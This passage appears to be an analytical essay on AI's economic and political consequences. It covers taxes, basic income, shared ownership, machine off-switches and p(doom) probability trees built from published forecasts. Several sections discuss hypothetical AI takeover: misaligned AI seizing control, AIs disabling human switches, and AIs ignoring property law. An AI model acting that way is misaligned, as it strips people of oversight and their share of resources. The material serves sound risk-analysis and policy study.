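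Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws become. These figures would show how much people had handed over, but not whether they had lost power or only delegated it. An owner whose loyal AI makes every decision may be getting exactly what she wants. She could test whether she was still in control by reversing some of its decisions, then checking whether the organisation obeyed and how much she lost as a result. If only the richest owners could do this without losing much, power would be concentrating in the hands of a few people. If even they would lose too much, Kulveit and colleagues would be right that the people at the top were losing control too.

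A deliberate seizure of power might give no such warning. Years without an attempt would be weak evidence of safety, because a group could have exclusive access to powerful AI for a long time before deciding to use it to seize power. Inspectors would learn more by checking who can give orders to the most capable systems and which orders those systems refuse.

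## Taxes, transfers and shared ownership as remedies

Governments can spread the gains from AI in many ways. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that American lawmakers are asking which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for. The complaint is fair, because the proposals do quite different things. Some change who receives income, some change who owns the machines, and a few change who controls them.

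### Paying everyone an income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment that a government makes to everyone, without conditions. No country has adopted one permanently. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally improved people's well-being and had little effect on how much they work.

A UBI's effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. In the earlier example, after automation, each of the ten households earns 10 in wages, and one also receives 900 from capital. Suppose the government pays every household 10. If it raises the money by taxing wages, each household pays 10 and gets 10 back, so incomes don't change. If it taxes capital instead, the income of the nine other households rises from 10 to 20, and the capital owner's falls from 910 to 820.

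Taxes on wages would not pay for much in any case once the labour share had fallen. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a government could raise this way, as a fraction of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the limit is 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, but less than 10% when it is 90%. All American taxes now total about 25% of output.

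### Taxing AI, and taxing what it runs on

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research into a token tax, which would add a percentage to that charge. A bill in the US House of Representatives would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

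Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could at first reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. The effect fades as income shifts from software to the scarcer hardware it runs on.

This result depends on treating a token tax as a tax on software alone. The price of tokens also covers chips and electricity, so a tax on the full price would take some of the hardware owners' income too. Korinek and Lockwood classify a token tax as a consumption tax if only final customers pay it. Its base would still be narrow, because the work of robots that build houses or grow food is not sold by the token.

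Growiec and colleagues conclude that, once machines do all the work, the measures that reliably keep inequality down are those that reach capital, including compute and robots. Their measure of inequality is the variance of incomes relative to the average. With full automation, it approaches

(1 − τ)² × (1 − ζ)² × (R / D)² × V,

where

- τ is the tax rate on income from capital;
- ζ is the fraction of capital that outsiders own;
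- R is the income that capital earns per resident, before tax and including the outsiders' part;
- D is the average resident's disposable income, including any UBI;
- V is the variance of residents' capital incomes relative to their average, which is large if a few people own most of the capital.

Wages and software do not appear in the expression because their shares of income have fallen to zero, so taxing either cannot change the result. Sharing out capital lowers V, and taxing capital lowers the first term.

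The tax reduces relative inequality only if people receive the revenue. For the world as a whole, ζ is zero, and if governments pay out everything they collect, D equals R. A 50% tax then cuts the variance to a quarter, which halves the typical gap between incomes. If governments instead spent the revenue in ways that added nothing to anyone's income, D would be half of R. The third term would then be four, cancelling the effect of the tax and leaving relative inequality unchanged.

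Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption while people still do most of the consuming. A capital tax discourages saving, but a steady consumption tax does not, because it takes the same percentage whether people spend now or later. It also taxes existing fortunes, since a 100% tax on purchases halves what they can buy. The government can then share the revenue equally.

A consumption tax is much less effective against owners who consume little. If an owner receives 1,000 and spends 50, a tax that takes half of that spending collects 25, or 2.5% of the income. The owner can invest the remaining 950 in more machines. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments would have to tax capital directly if owners, or the AIs themselves, reinvested nearly everything.

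Governments could also charge for machines before anyone builds them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, has governments cap the total amount of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and use the revenue to pay every citizen a dividend. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, the cap still lets economies double every year, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Growiec and colleagues regard the permits as equivalent to a capital tax that funds a UBI, but harder to evade because the owner pays up front.

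### Sharing out the capital

Under universal basic capital (UBC), everyone receives an equal holding of productive assets, such as shares in AI companies, and the income from it. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance, because the shares should pay a lot if AI replaces workers, and people still have their jobs if AI disappoints and the shares pay little. Sam Altman wanted to use taxes on capital to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

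With a sovereign wealth fund, the government holds assets for everyone. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's pays for public services. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American fund that would take half the shares of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though President Trump and OpenAI have suggested some kind of public stake.

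Sanders expects the fund to pay about $1,000 per person a year at first. Paying that to roughly 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year. The fund could pay out at most 5% of its value each year, so it would have to be worth at least $6.8 trillion, and the companies at least twice that. It could not sell any shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends, and Sanders concedes that many of them make no profit yet. The $1,000 therefore looks optimistic for the early years.

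*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, wherever the company was based. Signing would cost a company little, because it would probably never owe anything. But a company that did owe the money would be rich enough to fight the pledge for years, and competitors who had never signed could reinvest all their profits. The paper says the clause is no "bullet-proof solution". In *The Intelligence Dividend*, a forum post that tries to revive the idea, Valenti writes that it has mostly gone unused. The pledges by Anthropic's founders are different because they cover the founders' own shares, not the company's profits.

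### Twenty years of fast growth

As an invented example, suppose output is 100 per person and capital receives 40% of it. Three countries each begin by paying everyone 10. The first fixes the payment at 10, adjusted for inflation. The second pays 10% of output per person, and the third gives everyone an equal share in a quarter of all capital. Output then grows by 20% a year for twenty years, while capital's share of income rises to 100%.

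| | Payment at the start | Payment after 20 years | As a share of average income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | 10 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Payment indexed to output | 10 | 383 | 10% |
| Equal share in a quarter of capital | 10 | 958 | 25% |

Someone on the fixed payment can buy as much as before but has become very poor relative to people who own machines, and would struggle to compete with them for housing. The payment indexed to output keeps up with growth but does not gain from the shift of income from labour to capital, and only the third payment gains from both.

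A UBI equal to a quarter of capital income would pay the same 958. Growiec and colleagues also find that a capital tax with a properly indexed UBI distributes income the same way as UBC. The two differ in who owns the capital, and therefore in how easily someone could stop the payments.

### Ways the remedies could fail

Owners can avoid a tax by moving their capital abroad or making their profits appear in a country that hardly taxes them. Land cannot move, and governments can easily meter electricity, but Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Shares are safer because, as Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, shareholders receive their dividends wherever the company goes. A company could still leave before it had to hand over any shares, so the Sanders bill includes rules against that. Growiec and colleagues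 describe another answer, which is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country rather than the location of its headquarters.

Countries without AI companies have little AI capital to tax or share out. A token tax would help them somewhat because governments would collect it where the customers are, which Irwin and colleagues consider one of its main advantages. The sums may be small, though. If a country's residents spend 5% of their income on AI, a 10% tax raises at most 0.5% of that income. Residents would pay some of this themselves through higher prices, and only the part that sellers absorbed would be a gain from abroad. Irwin and colleagues say the question of who bears the tax still needs research.

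Customers could also avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on their own computers, since nobody would bill them. The United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, which would be harder to intimidate.

The government of a country without AI companies can buy foreign shares, as Norway's does, but poor countries have little money to invest. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend because most proposals are national, although the problem is global. Rich countries would have to fund it for people who cannot vote in their elections, and few of them now give even 0.7% of their national income in aid. But if their output grew 38-fold, as in the illustration, even 0.7% of it would equal 27% of what they produce today.

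Ownership can stop being widely shared if people sell their shares. If 5% of the remaining holders sold every year, only 36% of people would still have shares after twenty years. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people sold them cheaply and ownership soon became very concentrated. Growiec and colleagues therefore want UBC holdings to be impossible to transfer or accumulate. This would prevent people who urgently need money from selling, but without it the remedy would probably not last.

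The people who pay for a UBI also have good reason to campaign against it, and they can shrink its value without getting it repealed. If capital income grows by 20% a year and owners persuade the government to raise the payment by only 18%, recipients get 29% less after twenty years than if the payment had kept pace, and 57% less after fifty. UBC would be harder to take away, because nearly every voter would lose property. A sovereign fund gives less protection than UBC, since politicians decide what it pays. Alaska's governor cut the state fund's dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

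### Before or after wages fall

One reason to wait is that there is not yet much to share. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's profits from AI are at first too small to compensate the workers it displaces, so the government must also tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later the profits alone are enough. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a result by the economist Uwe Thuemmel that governments should subsidise robots at first, then tax them once they are cheap and inequality has widened.

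Governments have usually reformed taxes in response to changes in the economy. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives the modern income tax and the welfare state as examples and notes the response sometimes came late. But if the leverage argument is right, people who wait until they have lost their wages may no longer be able to make anyone act. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

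These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because governments can pass a law long before it raises money. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a token tax might apply only once AI brings transformative growth. Shares suit this approach even better, since people can own them for years before the shares pay much. Buying early provides the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood describe, though it may not be a bargain, because today's prices already include investors' hopes for AI.

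Ordinary saving also has to happen early. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* recommends spreading ownership of assets and cites the 401(k), an American retirement account that gave many workers a stake in financial markets. People pay into a 401(k) out of their wages, so it can help them build capital only while they have wages.

However, spreading ownership early may not be enough. Shareholders depend on courts to enforce their claims, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could tax away their dividends or let companies issue new shares to insiders. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value. Taxpayers keep this system going by paying for the courts that punish anyone who cheats. But Trammell and Ho also understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than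 continued cooperation among the rich.

### A share of control

Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Philanthropy gives none, and a UBI gives very little, since recipients can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. UBC lets people vote their own shares without going through the state.

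They acknowledge that the ranking is not strict. One fund with half the votes could stop a company from doing something dangerous, whereas 100 million small shareholders might never organise. But whoever controlled the government would control the fund. The president would appoint the seven members of Sanders's board, subject to Senate approval, so the fund could increase one person's power.

Sanders wants the public to be able to say no to harmful AI. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the scholars who devised the tax behind the bill, calls the public "owners with a voice" inside the companies. To have that voice, the public would need shares with enough votes to influence company decisions, which Anthropic's public shares do not have.

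At the far end of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen actual machines, with a device to direct, shut down or destroy them. People could then switch off capital much as workers now go on strike. One person's switch would make almost no difference, but millions together could stop a large part of the economy. Trammell and Ho warn that such switches would carry immense risks if governments introduced them badly. An enemy who learned to trigger them could also stop a large part of the economy.

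The switches would also have to be in every new machine. If only today's machines had them and the stock grew by 20% a year, those machines would be less than 3% of the total after twenty years, and their owners could threaten very little. The proposal to split a cryptographic key among the whole population has the same problem, because newly trained AIs might not need the key. Shared control therefore depends on inspectors who check the factories and data centres and stay loyal to the public.

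### If nobody can restrain the AI

On the uncontained branch, the remedies still have some use for as long as autonomous AIs obey human law.

| Remedy | Effect while AIs obey the law |
|---|---|
| Token or consumption tax | Misses most of the AI economy, because AIs that work for themselves do not buy what people buy |
| Capital tax that pays for a UBI | Can reach AI-owned capital, so it could keep people's income growing |
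| Universal basic capital or a sovereign fund | Shares income among people, but their part of the economy shrinks unless they also own part of the AIs' businesses |
| Windfall clause | Binds the company that signed it, but not an AI that keeps its own earnings |
| Switches on machines | Give people something to bargain with, but also give AIs a reason to disable them |

Korinek and Lockwood analyse a capital tax for an economy in which an AI owns all the capital and pursues aims of its own. They compare it to harvesting a tree. If people take too much now, the tree grows slowly and there is less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is

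1 − β,

where β is the value that people place on consumption next year relative to the same consumption now. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% a year of everything the AI has left after its own spending, including its machines. With less willingness to wait for future consumption and a 20% return on capital, the rate rises to about 11%. The calculation assumes an AI that always pays its taxes.

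If AIs stop respecting human property, Growiec and colleagues expect redistribution policies to "become irrelevant". Taxes, shares and pledges depend on courts that the AIs would ignore. An off switch might still work, but if people could reliably turn off the AIs' machines, they could restrain the AIs after all.

Compute permits could help earlier, because they limit how many machines anyone, including an AI that owns property, can build. AI-owned capital would then grow more slowly, giving governments more time to learn whether those AIs paid their taxes. The limit would work only as long as people could enforce it.

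## How probabilities are put on the branches

How much effort each remedy deserves depends partly on how likely the two branches are.

Forecasters usually break such a question into steps and use conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another has happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance of snow tomorrow, and a train is late half the time when it snows and one time in ten when it does not. The chance of snow and a late train is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The chance of a late train without snow is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. So the train has a 22% chance of being late. In a probability tree, forecasters likewise multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for paths that end in the same outcome.

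People ask most often about doom. Someone's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating this number and that people use "doom" for somewhat different outcomes. Two people who both say 10% may therefore have different events in mind.

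### Four questions about a takeover

Growiec and Prettner build p(doom) from four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events on its path have happened:

- p₁ is the chance that TAI arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people cannot interfere.
- p₃ is the chance that an AI that has taken over is misaligned.
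- p₄ is the chance that, if it is aligned at first, nobody can correct its aims later.

Doom follows either from a misaligned AI or from an aligned one that people cannot correct, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for these four numbers. They fill in a table with values of their own, chosen to give roughly the p(doom) that various public figures have stated. One row sets everything to one half and sits beside the name of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Another, beside Amodei's name, makes TAI certain and takeover fairly unlikely. The paper warns readers not to attribute the inputs to the people named. The two rows work out as

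0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875

and

1 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195.

The results are almost the same, but the futures behind them are very different.

| Outcome | All four at 0.5 | p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3, p₄ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No TAI | 50% | 0% |
| TAI without a takeover | 25% | 70% |
| Takeover by an AI that stays aligned | 6.25% | 10.5% |
| Doom | 18.75% | 19.5% |

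The second row of outcomes is roughly the safe-use branch, and the last two rows make up the uncontained branch. Both p(doom)s are about 20%, but safe use is nearly three times as likely in one set of estimates as in the other, a difference that p(doom) alone doesn't show.

The tree is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats doom as certain whenever an aligned AI cannot be corrected, though such an AI might never need correcting. It is also too optimistic, because it counts every outcome without a takeover as benign. By "benign", Growiec and Prettner mean only that AI does not destroy humanity's prospects, and they acknowledge that they have left out accidents and deliberate misuse. They have also left out the possibility that a few owners keep everything.

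### Adding the bad settlement

Let q be the chance of a bad economic settlement, in which most people have little income and little say, if TAI arrives and doom does not follow. The chance of reaching that point is p₁ − p(doom), so the chance of doom or a bad settlement is

p(doom) + q × (p₁ − p(doom)).

With all five values at one half, this is 0.1875 + 0.5 × 0.3125, or about 34%. With the inputs from the other row and the same q, it is about 60%. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how two people can agree on the probability of doom and still differ greatly in how much reason they have to worry about the settlement. The person who is sure that TAI is coming gives much more probability to futures in which ownership matters.

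There are reasons not to set q close to zero. In the interview that Reed wrote up, Geoffrey Irving expects that market forces would not guarantee people a good future even if superintelligence were aligned, because machines could both produce and consume everything. The AI would have to be aligned to protect people's access to resources and political influence. The earlier illustration gave TAI an 80% chance and a bad settlement 41%, which implies a q of about 51% if AI can be used safely.

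Using the same q on both branches is crude. If a benevolent AI ran everything, people might have plenty of income but no say. Someone who thought that was bad enough to count could set q to 1 on that path and leave it at one half on the other. In the first example, this raises the total only from 34% to about 38%, because that path was unlikely.

### A longer chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that step.

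| Step, given the ones before | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous versions that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
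| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the total at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. High and low values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, which he took as another reason not to rely on the number.

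One objection to such chains is that the steps are not independent. Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, with an even chance of each, and that three things must go wrong for a disaster. Each has a 20% chance of going wrong if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Viewed separately, each has a 50% chance, and a careless forecaster who multiplies these gets 12.5%. The right answer is

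0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26,

or about twice as much, because the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so in principle they allow for this. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier steps had come true.

The number of steps can also affect the answer. A forecaster who avoids going above 90% will give ten near-certainties a joint probability of 35%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by compressing his argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew his six-step answer. Extra routes to disaster raise the estimate instead. If Growiec and Prettner's tree had a third way for an AI in charge to fail, also at one half, the 19% would become 22%. The answer therefore depends on how the tree is drawn, even when every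 probability is set to one half.

Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could come by routes his steps leave out, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for other kinds of power-seeking. He does not include people using obedient AI to do harm. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that the framing biases estimates downwards, because it asks how the world might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. This is a good point, because multiplication makes whichever outcome the forecaster has broken into steps look unlikely. If lasting safety required five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the world would have only a 33% chance of achieving it.

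Many people object that nobody can know such numbers. There are no past cases to count, and a figure like 5.1% suggests more precision than the reasoning behind it can support. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. Carlsmith adds that a number makes disagreement easier to locate than a phrase like "significant risk". These replies justify using rough numbers, but not trusting them to the second digit.

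The spread of opinion is a better reason to distrust the estimates. Growiec and Prettner's table lists about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, both AI pioneers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) infers from disagreement this wide that at least one set of leading experts is fundamentally wrong. Research that Growiec and Prettner cite finds two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. In Growiec and Prettner's tree, these camps disagree mainly about p₂. With the other values at one half, raising p₂ from 1% to 100% raises p(doom) from 0.4% to 37.5%.

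### A tournament about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

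| | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 6% |

The last column comes from a follow-up survey, in which AGI meant roughly what Growiec and Prettner call TAI. Without assuming that AGI would arrive, the superforecasters who answered it had put the probability of extinction at 0.225% and the experts had put it at 2%. So learning that AGI was coming would roughly quadruple the superforecasters' estimate and triple the experts', but the two groups would still differ by a factor of six. Most of their dispute is about what AGI would do. Some sceptics in the tournament thought that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places, while the more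 worried forecasters replied that it might use up resources everyone needs.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. Hadshar suggests this may reflect good judgement, but superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

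*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The paper suggests that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. If so, the median forecast from such a group depends a good deal on who was invited.

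Very small probabilities need care. Superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that an estimate like this gives the probability only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is badly mistaken, and the true risk in that case is 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.001%, ten times the original estimate. A hidden mistake in an estimate of 5% could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

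By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those outcomes, a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

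The institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks such as extinction.

### Forecasts of power and income

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it described two possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity:

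| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The index used for the question currently classes China and Russia as authoritarian. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a chance of about 25% that at least two of the other eight will be too, and 5% that at least three will. On these figures, experts think AI is much more likely to accompany the loss of democracy in two large countries than to kill a tenth of humanity. This is some evidence about the political half of a bad settlement, but it is limited because a settlement would be lasting and worldwide, while the forecast covers only a few countries, where dictatorships might later fall.

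*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest forecasts about income. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Each person forecast how the American economy would develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, though businesses might be slow to use it.

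| Median forecast for 2050 | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth of households, as a share of the total | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
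| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Karger and colleagues report that, if AI progress is rapid, the experts expect economic growth of around 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55%. They attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to an ageing population.

These changes are large but have happened before. America grew about as fast after the Second World War, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in the late 1930s. Nothing in the table comes close to a labour share of zero. The economists mostly argued that change would be slow, because electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, and power supplies and chips may limit how quickly companies can use AI. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a collapse in the labour share by 2050, but we can't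 infer from it where the economy will settle after that.

The forecasts do support the milder claim that gains will be uneven. By 2050, output in the economists' rapid scenario is 25% higher than in their overall forecast, while the median household's income is only 7% higher. The median household would still be better off than it is today, which counts against the idea that most people will soon have little income in absolute terms.

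The economists were also much less certain than their medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for rapid progress, they found roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. The sample also calls for some caution because only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey, though weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

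Respondents also judged six policies. Economists expected a basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax, to leave growth unchanged and lower labor force participation by two percentage points, a larger effect on work than most trials have found. They expected a guaranteed public job to raise participation the most, by one or two points, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Far more of the economists, 71.8%, supported retraining, which they thought would help a little. Several respondents doubted that retraining could keep up if progress were rapid.

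Participation is a poor test of these policies if machines do most of the work, because a basic income is then meant to let people live without a job. Many respondents thought rapid progress would make redistribution more likely, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. These answers are more useful for estimating q. The leverage argument, however, implies that redistribution becomes less likely once governments no longer need workers. None of the six policies would give people shares in AI companies, so the survey is little help in judging what economists expect from shared ownership.

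### Correcting for faster progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so in 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

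Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had a similar experience within a few weeks. In January she guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, one model's estimated limit was already about 12 hours, up from about five, though the measurement was very uncertain.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI development, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. That is still close for a scenario that many people would have considered extreme.

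This record is a strong reason to raise p₁, and with it the chance of rapid progress. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, as the description that a panel of experts would say best matched AI in 2030. Suppose, to simplify, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and take the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's figures for a catastrophe by 2100. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the risk is

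0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2% ≈ 3.1%.

With a 50% chance the total is 6%, and with certainty it is 10%. Underestimating progress could therefore make a forecaster's total too low by at most a factor of about three, unless the conditional forecasts are also wrong.

The same correction changes the economists' forecasts of income even less. Someone certain of rapid progress would lower their forecast of the 2050 labour share only from 50% to 45%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy comes mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI will arrive.

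Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now. This record gives some reason to trust the economists, unlike the superforecasters' record on AI tests. But AI could not yet do most people's jobs during those years, and the economists' forecasts for a world in which it can are untested.

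## How much risk the gains are worth, and whether a bad settlement is a catastrophe

Deciding whether to build TAI requires weighing the probability of doom against the benefits. People accept an operation that kills one patient in twenty if they would otherwise die, but not if it would only straighten their teeth. Economists have tried to work out how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Their answers depend mostly on how much an already comfortable life improves with extra wealth, and on who gets the wealth.

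### The price of growth

Let V(without) be the value of people's lives without TAI and V(with) their value if TAI goes well, and count extinction as zero. The gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of survival times V(with) is greater than V(without). The highest acceptable risk is therefore

1 − V(without) / V(with).

To use this, we need a measure of how good life is at each level of consumption, which economists call utility. Set today's average consumption, c, at 1, and consider two possibilities:

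- Utility is 6 + ln c. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, however rich people already are.
- Utility is 7 − 1/c. Extra consumption soon stops mattering much, and utility can never exceed 7.

Both give 6 today. That number comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption.

Suppose TAI raises consumption from 1 to 54.6. On the first measure, utility rises from 6 to 10, and people should accept a 40% risk of extinction. On the second, utility rises only to 6.98, and they should accept a risk of about 14%. Even infinite consumption would barely change that 14% figure.

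The 54.6 also comes from Jones, who asks how long to keep running an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. At first, a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, so another year is worth it. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to goods, and they should stop when the risk is as bad as losing 10%. On the first measure, the stopping point comes after 40 years, by which time the total risk is 33%. This is below 40% because Jones stops when another year is no longer worthwhile, not when the whole gamble is only as good as not taking it. On the second measure, the stopping point comes after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

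If the annual risk were 2%, they should never start on either measure, because the first year would bring a 12% loss and a 10% gain. Jones made up both risks, and changing from one to the other cuts the answer from 40 years to none, so such a model is of little use for settling the question until someone knows the real risk.

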